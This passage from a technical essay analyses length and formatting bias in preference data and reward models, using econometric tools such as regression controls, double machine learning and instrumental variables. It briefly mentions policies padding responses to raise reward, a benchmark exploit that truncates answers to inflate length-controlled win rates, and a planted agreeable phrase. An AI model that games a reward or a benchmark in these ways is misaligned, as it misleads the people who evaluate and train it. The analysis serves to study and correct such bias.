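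With ideal data and an ideal model, the reward would therefore equal the annotators' utility for every response. In the running example, that utility is quality + 0.2 × length. The reward would still include the annotators' taste for length, but the weight on length would not include any of the effect of quality. The objection is right about this ideal case. Actual reward models depart from it because they represent the text imperfectly, their training data contain few responses in which length and quality diverge, and some influences on annotators' choices lie outside the text.

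### Quality that the model fails to represent

Almost no pair of responses appears in a dataset twice, so a reward model has to generalize from features that many texts share. These features need to capture everything that matters to the annotator. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that a model almost inevitably loses some information when it compresses text into a limited set of numbers. A human reader may notice information in the text that the model's representation omits. For example, an annotator might spot a subtle error in a proof, while the reward model's representation captures only that the proof is detailed and well organized.

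Lin and colleagues study how well models perform on new kinds of data, but their approach also indicates what limits the bias in the weight a reward gives to length. Their bound depends on how much the missing information would improve predictions of the outcome, how much it would help distinguish the new data from the training data, and how closely these two gains are related. The data alone do not reveal these quantities, so analysts have to assume plausible values, which they can benchmark against variables they observe.

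An imperfect measure of quality leaves some of the bias in place. Suppose the analyst in the running example measures quality with noise of variance 1. Given length, quality also has a variance of 1, so only half of the measure's remaining variance reflects quality. A regression of utility on length and the measure therefore gives the measure a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. Length still helps to predict quality, so it gets a weight of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, which means the measure removes only half of the bias.

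Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, shows the same effect in a simulation. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content and its length. The preference rating is twice the content quality plus random noise, so length has no effect on it. The simulated reward model's inputs are length and a noisy measure of content quality. An ordinary regression of the rating on these two inputs gives length a weight of about 0.53, so padding a response raises its score.

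This is a useful answer to the objection, because the reward model has some information about everything that matters and still gives length a false weight. But the simulation does not show that real reward models measure content this poorly, because the figure of 0.53 depends on the amount of noise Fokoué chose.

Fokoué's remedy is less convincing. It uses double machine learning, which predicts both the rating and the content measure from length, then relates the parts of each that length doesn't predict. Fokoué reports that the corrected model gives length a weight of about zero, which matches its true effect in the simulation.

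However, the procedure does not estimate a weight for length. That weight is zero only because the final reward leaves length out. When the first predictions are linear, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem implies that the second step gives content the same weight as the original regression did. In the running example with the noisy measure, the remedy would again give length a weight of zero instead of the true 0.2, and quality a weight of 0.5 instead of the true 1. Recovering the true weights would require more information, such as the amount of noise in the measure. Fokoué separately suggests using randomly assigned response templates as an instrument.

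A developer might still want a reward that gives length no weight. That is a decision about what to reward, and the simulation provides no evidence about whether annotators like length.

### Too few long, poor responses and short, good ones

A reward model learns to separate length from quality mainly from pairs in which the longer response is worse. These make up about 30% of pairs in the running example, but only 0.7% (around ten of 1,530) of the legal comparisons that Yang and colleagues collected. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers which are both complete and succinct are also rare, because completeness usually takes elaboration. Separating the effects of two features that occur together very often takes a lot of data, and it would be impossible if they always occurred together.

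Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labeled pairs of responses using an invented reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then trained reward models on the text and labels from samples in which the two features were correlated to different degrees. The table shows how often the models picked the right response in new pairs, first from the same distribution and then from one in which the correlation was negative.

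| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on the reversed data fell by almost 7 points as the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy on data similar to the training data hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The models did worse on the reversed data even when the training correlation was 0, so part of the gap has other causes. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, which suggests the problem is common in practice. Both features are desirable, but the same difficulty would arise with length and quality.

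Yang and colleagues created the missing kind of pair for their legal tasks by generating a new version of each weaker output that was longer than the excellent one. Lawyers who had judged the original pair then compared the excellent output with the new version. Over 300 comparisons, the excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, this result would mean that length accounts for about 13 points of the original 20-point advantage over chance and everything else for about 7. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share not due to length. Yang and colleagues caution that the longer versions may contain more useful analysis. The experiment therefore shows that making the weaker output longer changes lawyers' choices, but does not establish whether they were rewarding length or added substance.

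In their original data, the lawyers chose the better and longer output between 64% and 71% of the time, with no clear trend across length gaps from under 337 words to over 961. They may have responded more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was. The running example instead assumes that every extra unit of length has the same effect.

### Context outside the text

The medical example violates unconfoundedness because the people who score the most detailed answers differ from those who score the others. A reward model whose only input is the text has no information about who scored it, so it could learn that people in general prefer detailed answers to specialized questions, when only experts do. Users' objectives can have a similar effect when users write their own prompts.

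*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site that collects people's comparisons of language models, warns that response speed may also influence votes. Faster responses may seem more fluent or reliable. Longer responses usually take more time to generate, a delay that the text doesn't show, so a dislike of waiting could make people appear to like length less than they do.

Variables can be omitted even though everyone reads the same text. A developer usually does not know which merits of a text the reward model has failed to represent, whereas an analyst studying demand often knows which variables are missing, such as a car's styling. The developer therefore has less basis for guessing the size or direction of the bias.

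### Should a taste count once someone has measured it?

Suppose an analyst has solved all these problems and knows the effect of length on utility is 0.2. The estimate does not determine whether a reward should include that effect. Quality is defined as whatever the developer means the reward to capture, so if the developer decides that annotators' liking for length should count, that liking becomes part of quality.

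One view is that such an attribute should count as something people value. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that developers collect preferences largely for questions with no correct answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. A liking for detail or lists may be as legitimate as a liking for a certain tone, and a developer who removes it substitutes their own taste for the users'. *compar:IA* lends some support to this view. It attributes many such effects to ordinary tendencies in human judgment rather than annotation errors, and describes stylistic bias as hard to separate from genuine preference.

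The opposing view is that choices are an imperfect guide to what people want. Lambert cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued that choosing something is not the same as preferring it, and Albert Hirschman, who argued that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone might pick a flattering reply and still wish the assistant did not flatter.

The case for discounting a taste is strongest when it leads people to worse outcomes by their own standards. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment presumably wanted to know which answers were correct, and longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell. In medicine, where the stakes are higher, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, while preference scores were negatively associated with ratings of accuracy and harmlessness.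 These correlations are a reason not to treat the choices as a measure of clinical quality, though they do not prove that length caused the choices.

Researchers who measure bias also take a position on this question, because they need a standard to measure it against. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how strongly people and reward models relied on surface attributes in the same edited pairs, and treated reliance beyond the human level as excessive. Fein and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same. They explicitly rejected the goal of making rewards neutral about length overall. In the running example, these standards lead to different rewards:

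| Standard | Reward |
|---|---|
| Match the annotators' own taste | quality + 0.2 × length |
| Ignore length when quality is equal | quality |
| Remove all correlation with length | quality − 0.5 × length |

In the pair where A is 2 units longer only because of padding, A scores 0.4 higher than the other response under the first reward in the table, the same under the second and 1 lower under the third. The third reward penalizes the longer of two equally good responses because it offsets the higher average quality of longer responses.

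Developers can answer this question separately for each attribute and task. For example, they could count a liking for lists in recipes and discount a liking for long explanations in medical advice. But they need to decide before they correct the reward, because the decision determines whether the 0.2 is an error to remove or part of what the policy should learn.

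## What does controlling for the attribute achieve?

Once a developer has decided that a taste for length should not count, the simplest correction is to give length its own term in the choice model:

P(A over B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) )

Here s is the score that the developer wants to keep, and γ is the weight on length. After estimating both, the developer sets the length difference to zero to predict how people would choose between responses of equal length. For an existing reward model, the equivalent step is to subtract γ × length from every score.

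If the quality measure s doesn't capture all of the quality that comes with length, omitted variable bias makes the length coefficient γ too large. Correcting for length then removes some real quality along with the preference for length itself.

### Leaderboards that control for style

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, with one score for each language model. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added four features to this regression: the response's length in tokens and its counts of markdown headers, bold elements and lists.

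P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

β is a model's score, and each z compares the two responses on one feature:

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the sum gives a 20-token gap more weight when the answers are short. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The corrected ranking uses the β scores alone, which is equivalent to setting every z to zero. These scores act as fixed effects, so the style coefficients depend on how votes vary with style after allowing for each model's average strength.

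After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking to below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the response's tone, which a Gemini model classified into five categories. They also fitted a version with only these new features.

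| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

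Length had by far the largest coefficient. One unit on the scaled measure of length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest to 56%, while one unit on the measure of headers raises it to less than 51%. With all the controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

The table also shows omitted variable bias. The coefficient on a very positive tone is about 50% larger when the regression leaves out length and formatting, presumably because enthusiastic responses tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. The coefficient on length could be too large for the same reason, since the regression has no measure of how good each response is.

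With a single coefficient, the regression also treats a harsh tone the same way whether or not the user asked for it. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me".

Both teams warn that their analyses are observational. Li and colleagues note, for example, that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They planned randomized trials to deal with this.

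This could distort a ranking. In the running example, suppose model A's responses contain one more unit of substance than model B's on average, and the two models are otherwise the same. A's true lead in quality is 1, and its lead in utility is 1.2 because annotators also like the extra length. Longer responses from the same model also tend to be better, so the regression estimates a weight of 0.7 on length (ignoring the shrinkage of logit coefficients). Setting the length difference to zero leaves A with a lead of 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, half its true lead in quality.

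If A's extra unit is padding instead, the models are equally good, but A's corrected score is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 relative to B's. In both cases the control favors the more concise model. A concise model could rise after style control because of its substance or because the correction is excessive, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

The choice of controls also matters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes from users of the company's chat application. Responses 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The regression controls for differences in length, number of markdown elements and loading time. The table gives the rank of five models under each control.

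| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Controlling for markdown is fairly easy to defend for o3, which rose from ninth to fifth with it. OpenAI's API often returned o3's answers without markdown, so their lack of formatting had little to do with their content.

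The control for loading time is harder to justify. Users preferred slower responses, other things equal, although *compar:IA* had suggested that speed makes a response seem more reliable. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of careful thought, but notes that unobserved confounders could explain the result. If a model's answers improve when it thinks for longer, the coefficient on loading time will include some of that improvement. The control would then penalize Claude's thinking version for time it spent improving its answers.

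### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and mediators

Arena's method followed an earlier correction for an automated benchmark. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this regression to its judgments:

P(model m beats baseline b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × difficulty of the instruction )

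The θ terms are the models' general strengths, and the ψ terms allow some models to cope better than others with difficult instructions. The variable d is the length difference divided by its standard deviation, and tanh levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a fairly large one. The corrected win rate is the win probability calculated without the length term and averaged over all instructions.

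Before the correction, the baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise to 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence that this rise wasn't due to chance was fairly weak (p = 0.07).

The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favored length more than Arena's voters did. It does not show that the corrected win rate measures quality, because the Arena ranking also reflected the voters' preference for length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison with more Arena models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The correlation with the ordinary Arena ranking rose only from 0.944 to 0.953, while the correlation with a length-controlled version of the ranking rose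 from 0.917 to 0.969.

A regression control can also create new ways to game a benchmark. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers nearly always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to their length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model first, reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

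These controls are now used beyond AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues used length-controlled win rates to evaluate their correction for reward models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists regressing out the effect of length as one of the usual corrections for reward models.

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a variable that carries part of one thing's effect on another. A model affects the length of its answers, and length affects which answer the judge prefers. Their regression aims to estimate the direct effect, which is how much the judge would favor the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

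Controlling for a mediator is an error when the analyst wants the total effect. Suppose a developer trains a model to show its working and wants to know whether users find the answers more helpful. Showing the working makes answers longer, so length is a mediator. In a regression that includes length, the coefficient on the new model measures the benefit of showing the working at a fixed length, which would mean cutting something else. If users benefit from the extra explanation, the coefficient on length could capture most of that benefit, and the analyst could conclude that the training hardly helped.

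### Removing the trend from reward scores

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists an even simpler correction, dividing the reward by response length. This has a basic flaw, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. Suppose a 100-word response scores 2 and a 200-word response scores 3. After division, the shorter response scores higher, at 0.02 compared with 0.015. Subtracting 4 from both original scores would not change the predicted choice between them, but after division the longer response would score higher, at −0.005 compared with −0.02.

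Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration avoids this problem. It assumes that a reward model's score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the scores and lengths of many responses.
2. Estimate the average score at each length with a locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each point and gives nearby responses more weight.
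3. Subtract this average from each response's score.

The method needs no retraining, and calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points, or 3.1 with a fixed length penalty added.

This gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because always choosing the shorter response gets 60% of RewardBench's comparisons right. Almost any correction that favors shorter responses would therefore raise accuracy. The average gain was largest when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated trend, which leaves a reward that is higher for shorter responses.

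They also used calibrated scores to label training data for DPO. With Llama 3 8B and the FsfairX reward model, the policy's length-controlled win rate was 41.8% using the original scores and 51.4% using the calibrated ones. This win rate already corrects for length, so the average score on eight other benchmarks is a more independent check. That average was 60.5 with the original scores and 61.9 with the calibrated ones, but it was 62.7 before any DPO training.

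Calibration assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, so that the whole trend is bias. This assumption is often doubtful, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* does not discuss it. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the reward came from a checklist. Criteria that required something to be present made up 90% of the weight, and longer responses to the same prompt satisfied more of them. If such a checklist captures what makes a response good, quality rises with length.

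The assumption also fails in the running example. If a reward model has learned the annotators' utility perfectly, its score is quality + 0.2 × length. This score rises by an average of 0.7 per unit of length, and calibration subtracts all of it. A response that is one unit longer and 0.5 higher in quality therefore loses its entire lead of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Subtracting only the annotators' taste for length, 0.2 per unit, would have left it ahead by 0.5.

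Across all pairs in the example, the uncorrected reward ranks the better response higher about 95% of the time, and the overcorrected reward does so only about 80% of the time. Removing the whole trend would improve the ranking only if annotators' taste for length were above 1.5 per unit, and in the example it is 0.2. These figures apply to pairs like those in the data, but a policy in training can add padding whenever that raises its reward, which gives the developer a stronger reason to remove even a small taste for length.

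Huang and colleagues recognize that quality and length may be related, so they offer a calibration constant that sets how much of the trend to subtract. In the running example, the right constant is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. The developer can't work out this number from the scores and lengths alone, and needs outside knowledge of how quality varies with length.

### Building the correction into training

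Other methods change how the reward model learns. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict the annotators' choices. The training objective is:

loss = preference loss + |correlation of quality head with length| − correlation of length head with length + overlap between the heads' weights

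After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality head.

The researchers tested the method on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations and ratings from human volunteers. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When eight students compared responses of similar length, they preferred those from policies trained with the quality head to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty.

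The quality head still tends to score longer responses higher, despite its low correlation with length. The annotators chose the longer response in 66% of test pairs. The quality head agreed with them in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they chose the shorter response. This implies that it scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. One possible reason is that the training objective measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while each choice is between two responses to the same prompt.

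Even if the method worked perfectly, it could overcorrect. In the running example, the length head would have to take the full 0.7 × length to leave a quality head uncorrelated with length. The quality head would then equal quality − 0.5 × length, the same overcorrected reward that calibration produces.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter penalty. They sort responses into bins by length and compare the whole distribution of scores in each pair of bins, using a measure of distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

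loss = preference loss + λ × (sum of the MMDs between all pairs of bins)

A high λ pushes the reward model to give short and long responses the same distribution of scores. The goal is counterfactual invariance, meaning that a response's score would stay the same if only its length changed.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence from length does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Independence is necessary for invariance in their causal diagram, but not in the running example. There, a reward equal to quality is counterfactually invariant, since padding does not change it, yet it is correlated with length. Removing the correlation gives quality − 0.5 × length, which is not invariant because padding lowers it.

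The method can also handle attributes other than length. Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, and trained policies on the resulting rewards. With an ordinary reward model, 92.7% of test prompts had the phrase in all 50 sampled responses. The penalty reduced this share to 62.6%. A conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, reduced it to 19.8%.

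The conditional version has an advantage when an attribute really is more common in good responses. It compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, so responses with the attribute can still score higher on average because they were chosen more often.

The experiment shows that the MMD penalty can remove a planted phrase, but the experiment is a poor test of sycophancy because the users in the prompts always suggested the correct answer, so agreeing with them was appropriate. The results for length are ambiguous. Policies trained with the MMD penalty achieved better win rates at a given length than those trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. But stronger MMD penalties led the reward models to rank shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues interpret this as less bias, but it could also be overcorrection.

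All these methods require the developer to name the attribute in advance. CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this. It divides the reward model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. The training objective has four main elements:

- The causal part must predict the annotators' choices.
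- A penalty limits how much information the causal part holds.
- The two parts together must be able to reconstruct the original representation.
- A second predictor tries to predict choices from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the predictor fail.

CausalRM predicted choices somewhat more accurately than a standard reward model, at 70.1% against 67.9% on math and 72.3% against 70.6% on dialogue. The gains were slightly larger on datasets unlike the training data. In the experiment where a planted phrase lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, it lowered CausalRM's by only 1.7.

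It is not clear from the objective why this works. If annotators like length, length helps predict their choices, so the objective rewards including it in the causal part. The second predictor adds to this pressure by pushing anything that predicts choices out of the non-causal part. The limit on information may reduce the model's reliance on some superficial features, but the objective does not distinguish features that reflect quality from those that annotators merely like.

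### Partialling out and double machine learning

An analyst who has a measure of quality can estimate the taste for length without removing the whole trend. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows how a linear regression does this. The coefficient on length in a regression that also includes quality is the same as the result of three smaller regressions, a procedure called partialling out. In the running example, with quality measured exactly, they are:

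1. Regress length on quality. The slope is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, and the residual is the part of length that quality does not predict.
2. Regress utility on quality. The slope is 1 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 1.13, and the residual is 0.2 × (the residual from step 1) + error.
3. Regress the residual from step 2 on the residual from step 1. The slope is 0.2, the true taste for length.

The theorem is exact for linear regressions, such as a regression of reward scores on length, but not for a logit fitted to choices.

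Quality rarely has a simple linear relationship with measurable features. Double machine learning therefore replaces the first two regressions with flexible predictions. *Estimating Representative Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2025) describes the basic model, which in this setting would be:

utility = θ × length + g(X) + error

length = h(X) + u

X contains the measured features of a response, and g and h can take any shape. The analyst trains one model to predict utility from X and another to predict length from X, then regresses the utility residuals on the length residuals to estimate θ. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that X can include text or images.

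The method has two safeguards against the flexible models' errors, cross-fitting and orthogonality (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017, *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*). In cross-fitting, the analyst computes each residual with a model trained on other data, so that overfitting does not make the residuals too small. Orthogonality means that the two models' errors affect the estimate mainly through their product. If both errors are around 0.1, the resulting bias is around 0.01.

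Neither safeguard helps with a confounder that is missing from X. The method assumes unconfoundedness, which here means that length is as good as random among responses with the same measured features. If X doesn't capture all of the quality that correlates with length, the estimate of θ still has omitted variable bias. In the running example, partialling out with no measure of quality would return 0.7.

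Putting the full text into X would include every merit that an annotator could see, but it would also make θ impossible to estimate. The text determines its own length, so X would predict length perfectly and leave no residual variation. The analyst needs a summary of the text that captures quality without also revealing length, and it is hard to know whether a given summary does so.

Sensitivity analysis can show how much an unmeasured confounder might matter. *confoundvis* (2026), which describes a software package for this purpose, gives a bound for double machine learning:

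|bias| ≤ |ρ| × √( c_Y × c_D / (1 − c_D) ) × S

c_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder explains. In a simple linear case, c_D is the corresponding share for length. ρ measures how closely the two parts of the bias are related, and S is a scale factor that the analyst can estimate from the data.

Suppose the outcome is the score of the perfect reward model in the running example, and the analyst has no measure of quality. Then S is 0.71. Quality explains all the remaining variation in the score and a third of the variation in length, so c_Y = 1, c_D = 1/3 and ρ = 1. The bound is √0.5 × 0.71 = 0.5, which is exactly the bias. But the analyst would have to guess c_Y, c_D and ρ. An analyst who assumed that quality explains only a tenth of the variation in length would get a bound of 0.24 and conclude that the taste for length is between 0.46 and 0.94, which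 excludes the true value of 0.2.

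## What could serve as an instrument for length, formatting or sycophancy?

An analyst who can't measure quality can use an instrument, something that changes the length of responses for reasons unrelated to their quality. For example, a developer could flip a coin before generating each response and, on heads, instruct the model to restate the question first. The heads responses will be longer, but because they were chosen by chance, they should contain as much substance on average as the others. If annotators prefer them more often, the likely reason is the extra length.

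Economists usually have to find instruments in events outside their control, such as a new tax, but developers generate the responses themselves, so they can create random differences at will. It is harder to create a difference that changes length and nothing else that annotators care about.

### Three conditions and a ratio

An instrument for length has to shift response length (relevance), be unrelated to everything else that affects choices (independence), and affect choices only through length (exclusion). Assigning the instrument at random ensures independence.

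As before, each term below is a difference between two responses. Suppose utility is b × length + quality + error. Taking the covariance of both sides with the instrument gives:

Cov(instrument, utility) = b × Cov(instrument, length) + Cov(instrument, quality + error)

Independence and exclusion make the last term zero. Relevance means that Cov(instrument, length) is not zero, so the analyst can divide by it:

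b = Cov(instrument, utility) / Cov(instrument, length)

When the instrument is a coin flip, the estimate is the gain in utility from heads divided by the gain in length from heads. Two-stage least squares gives the same answer by regressing length on the instrument and then utility on the predicted length. The economist Philip Wright introduced both estimators in a 1928 book on tariffs, according to the survey by Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2022), *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning*.

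In the running example, z is wordiness that adds nothing useful. Suppose it comes from random instructions that the analyst has recorded, so z can serve as the instrument. Each unit of z adds one unit of length, so Cov(z, length) = 1. It affects utility only through the taste for length, so Cov(z, utility) = 0.2. The estimate is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, which is the true taste for length, whereas a regression on length alone gave 0.7.

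Now suppose that restating the question helps readers, so that each unit of z also raises quality by 0.3. Cov(z, utility) and the estimate are then both 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. In general, the bias equals the instrument's effect on quality divided by its effect on length. As with omitted variable bias, more data would not remove this bias, and the choices and lengths would not reveal it.

A flawed instrument can still be better than none. With this change to the example, regressing utility on length alone would give 0.2 + 1.3 / 2 = 0.85.

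### Why fitted values don't work in a logit

These calculations use utility, but the analyst observes only choices. If the outcome is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, the ratio estimates how much an extra unit of length changes A's chance of winning, which is about 3.6 percentage points in the running example. This estimate is enough to show that length matters, but a developer who wants to subtract the taste for length from a reward needs the effect in units of utility.

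Predicting length from the instrument and then putting the predicted lengths into a logit shrinks the coefficient on length. The unpredicted part of length joins the error, and the larger error makes the logit coefficient smaller, as it did when the analyst left out quality. The same method works in a linear regression because the unpredicted part of length is unrelated to the predicted part.

In the running example, the predicted length is z. The rest of utility, 1.2m + e, is added to the logistic error and raises its variance by 1.44 + 0.5 = 1.94, from 3.29 to 5.23. This shrinks the coefficient from 0.2 to roughly 0.2 / √(5.23 / 3.29) ≈ 0.16, though the exact figure is closer to 0.15. A developer who subtracted 0.15 × length from the annotators' utility would leave about a quarter of the taste for length in the reward.

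The analyst could undo this shrinkage if it were the same for every pair, but it may not be. An instruction to give more detail could make responses both longer and more variable in length, and the size of the error would then depend on the instrument. Petrin and Train instead use a control function, which keeps the actual price in the choice model.

### Where demand studies find instruments

Costs are the most natural instruments for price. Wu and colleagues give the example of fuel, which raises the price of airline tickets without making the flights more appealing. But expensive fuel also makes driving more expensive, which could increase demand for flights. Many costs also affect every competing product about equally, so they are of little use for estimating how buyers choose between products.

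A second kind of instrument, named after the economist Jerry Hausman, uses the prices the same firm charges in other markets. Petrin and Train used it to study the television choices of 11,810 households in 172 local markets. Their instrument for a cable package's price was the average price the same operator charged elsewhere. If an operator's costs are similar everywhere, its prices elsewhere will predict its local price without depending on the quality of local programming.

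The standard objection is that demand can also rise in many markets at once, for example after a national advertising campaign. Prices elsewhere would then be related to unobserved local demand. When Petrin and Train replaced these instruments with demographic data, their estimate of buyers' sensitivity to price rose. They note that one would expect this if the original instruments had reflected shared changes in demand.

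The third kind of instrument, the characteristics of rival products, comes from Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes's method of estimating demand, known as BLP. These characteristics affect a car's price because a car with many close rivals has to sell at a lower markup than one with few. The instrument requires them to be unrelated to unobserved demand, which is doubtful because firms design their products with demand in mind.

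BLP instruments help little with preference data. A language model usually writes its response without seeing the other one, so the length of response B doesn't influence the length of response A. But *Micro Data* (2022) finds that data on individual choices, such as preference data, remove the need for BLP instruments. Instruments for price remain essential, and the equivalent here would be instruments for length and other surface attributes.

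### Random instructions and token limits

The simplest candidate for length is a random instruction to be brief or detailed. The developer should draw it separately for each response, since giving both responses the same instruction might leave no difference in length. Annotators shouldn't see the instruction, or they may judge how well the response followed it.

Instructions about verbosity can have a large effect on win rate. Dubois and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 9.4% when asked to be concise and 23.2% when asked for as much detail as possible.

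Exclusion is doubtful, however, because a request for detail is partly a request for content. The prompt for detailed responses in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) includes "Cover all relevant aspects thoroughly," so those responses could win because they are more complete.

Dubois and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. After they corrected for length, GPT-4's win rate still rose from 21.6% with the concise instruction to 33.8% with the detailed one, while Mixtral's was almost unchanged, at 23.0% and 23.2%. The detailed instruction may have improved GPT-4's answers in ways other than length, although an imperfect correction could also explain the remaining gap.

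A narrower instruction, such as "restate the question" or "repeat the conclusion", is more likely to add only length. Even then, *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that instructing a model to change one concept may also change others that usually accompany it in real text. For example, a model told to pad its answers might also adopt a more formal tone.

The developer can check for such changes by comparing accuracy with and without the instruction on questions with known answers. A difference would show that exclusion fails. Equal accuracy would be reassuring, but the responses could still differ in clarity or relevance. The developer can also test prompts on which the instruction hardly changes length. If the instruction still changes annotators' choices there, it must be affecting those choices through something other than length.

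A random token limit always shortens long responses, but it also removes content. In the running example, suppose the limit removes padding and substance in equal amounts. For each unit of length lost, utility falls by 0.5 because of the lost substance and by 0.2 because annotators like length. The estimate is therefore 0.7, the same as without an instrument.

The real bias could be even larger, because answers often end with their conclusion and annotators may dislike a response that stops mid-sentence. Stating the limit in the prompt would help the model finish in time, but it would also affect what the model leaves out, which brings back the problem with instructions to be brief.

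### Random templates and Fokoué's proposal

For formatting, a developer could randomly assign templates, such as a bulleted list, headed sections or plain paragraphs. These clearly change the format, but they may also change the content. A heading such as "Risks" could prompt the model to discuss risks it would otherwise have left out, while a list might lead it to drop the reasoning that connects one point to the next.

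Fokoué's proposed remedy for reward models that rely on surface features requires an instrument that affects preferences only through the true quality of the response, such as "randomly assigned response templates that constrain format independently of content". Fokoué then estimates the effect of quality on preferences using the ratio above, with quality in place of length.

A template that changes the format but not the content is not a valid instrument for quality. It fails the relevance condition because it does not shift quality, and it fails exclusion because it can affect choices through annotators' liking for the format. Suppose a template does happen to raise quality by 0.05, but also adds 0.3 to utility because annotators like lists. The estimated effect of quality is then (0.05 + 0.3) / 0.05 = 7, when the true effect is 1.

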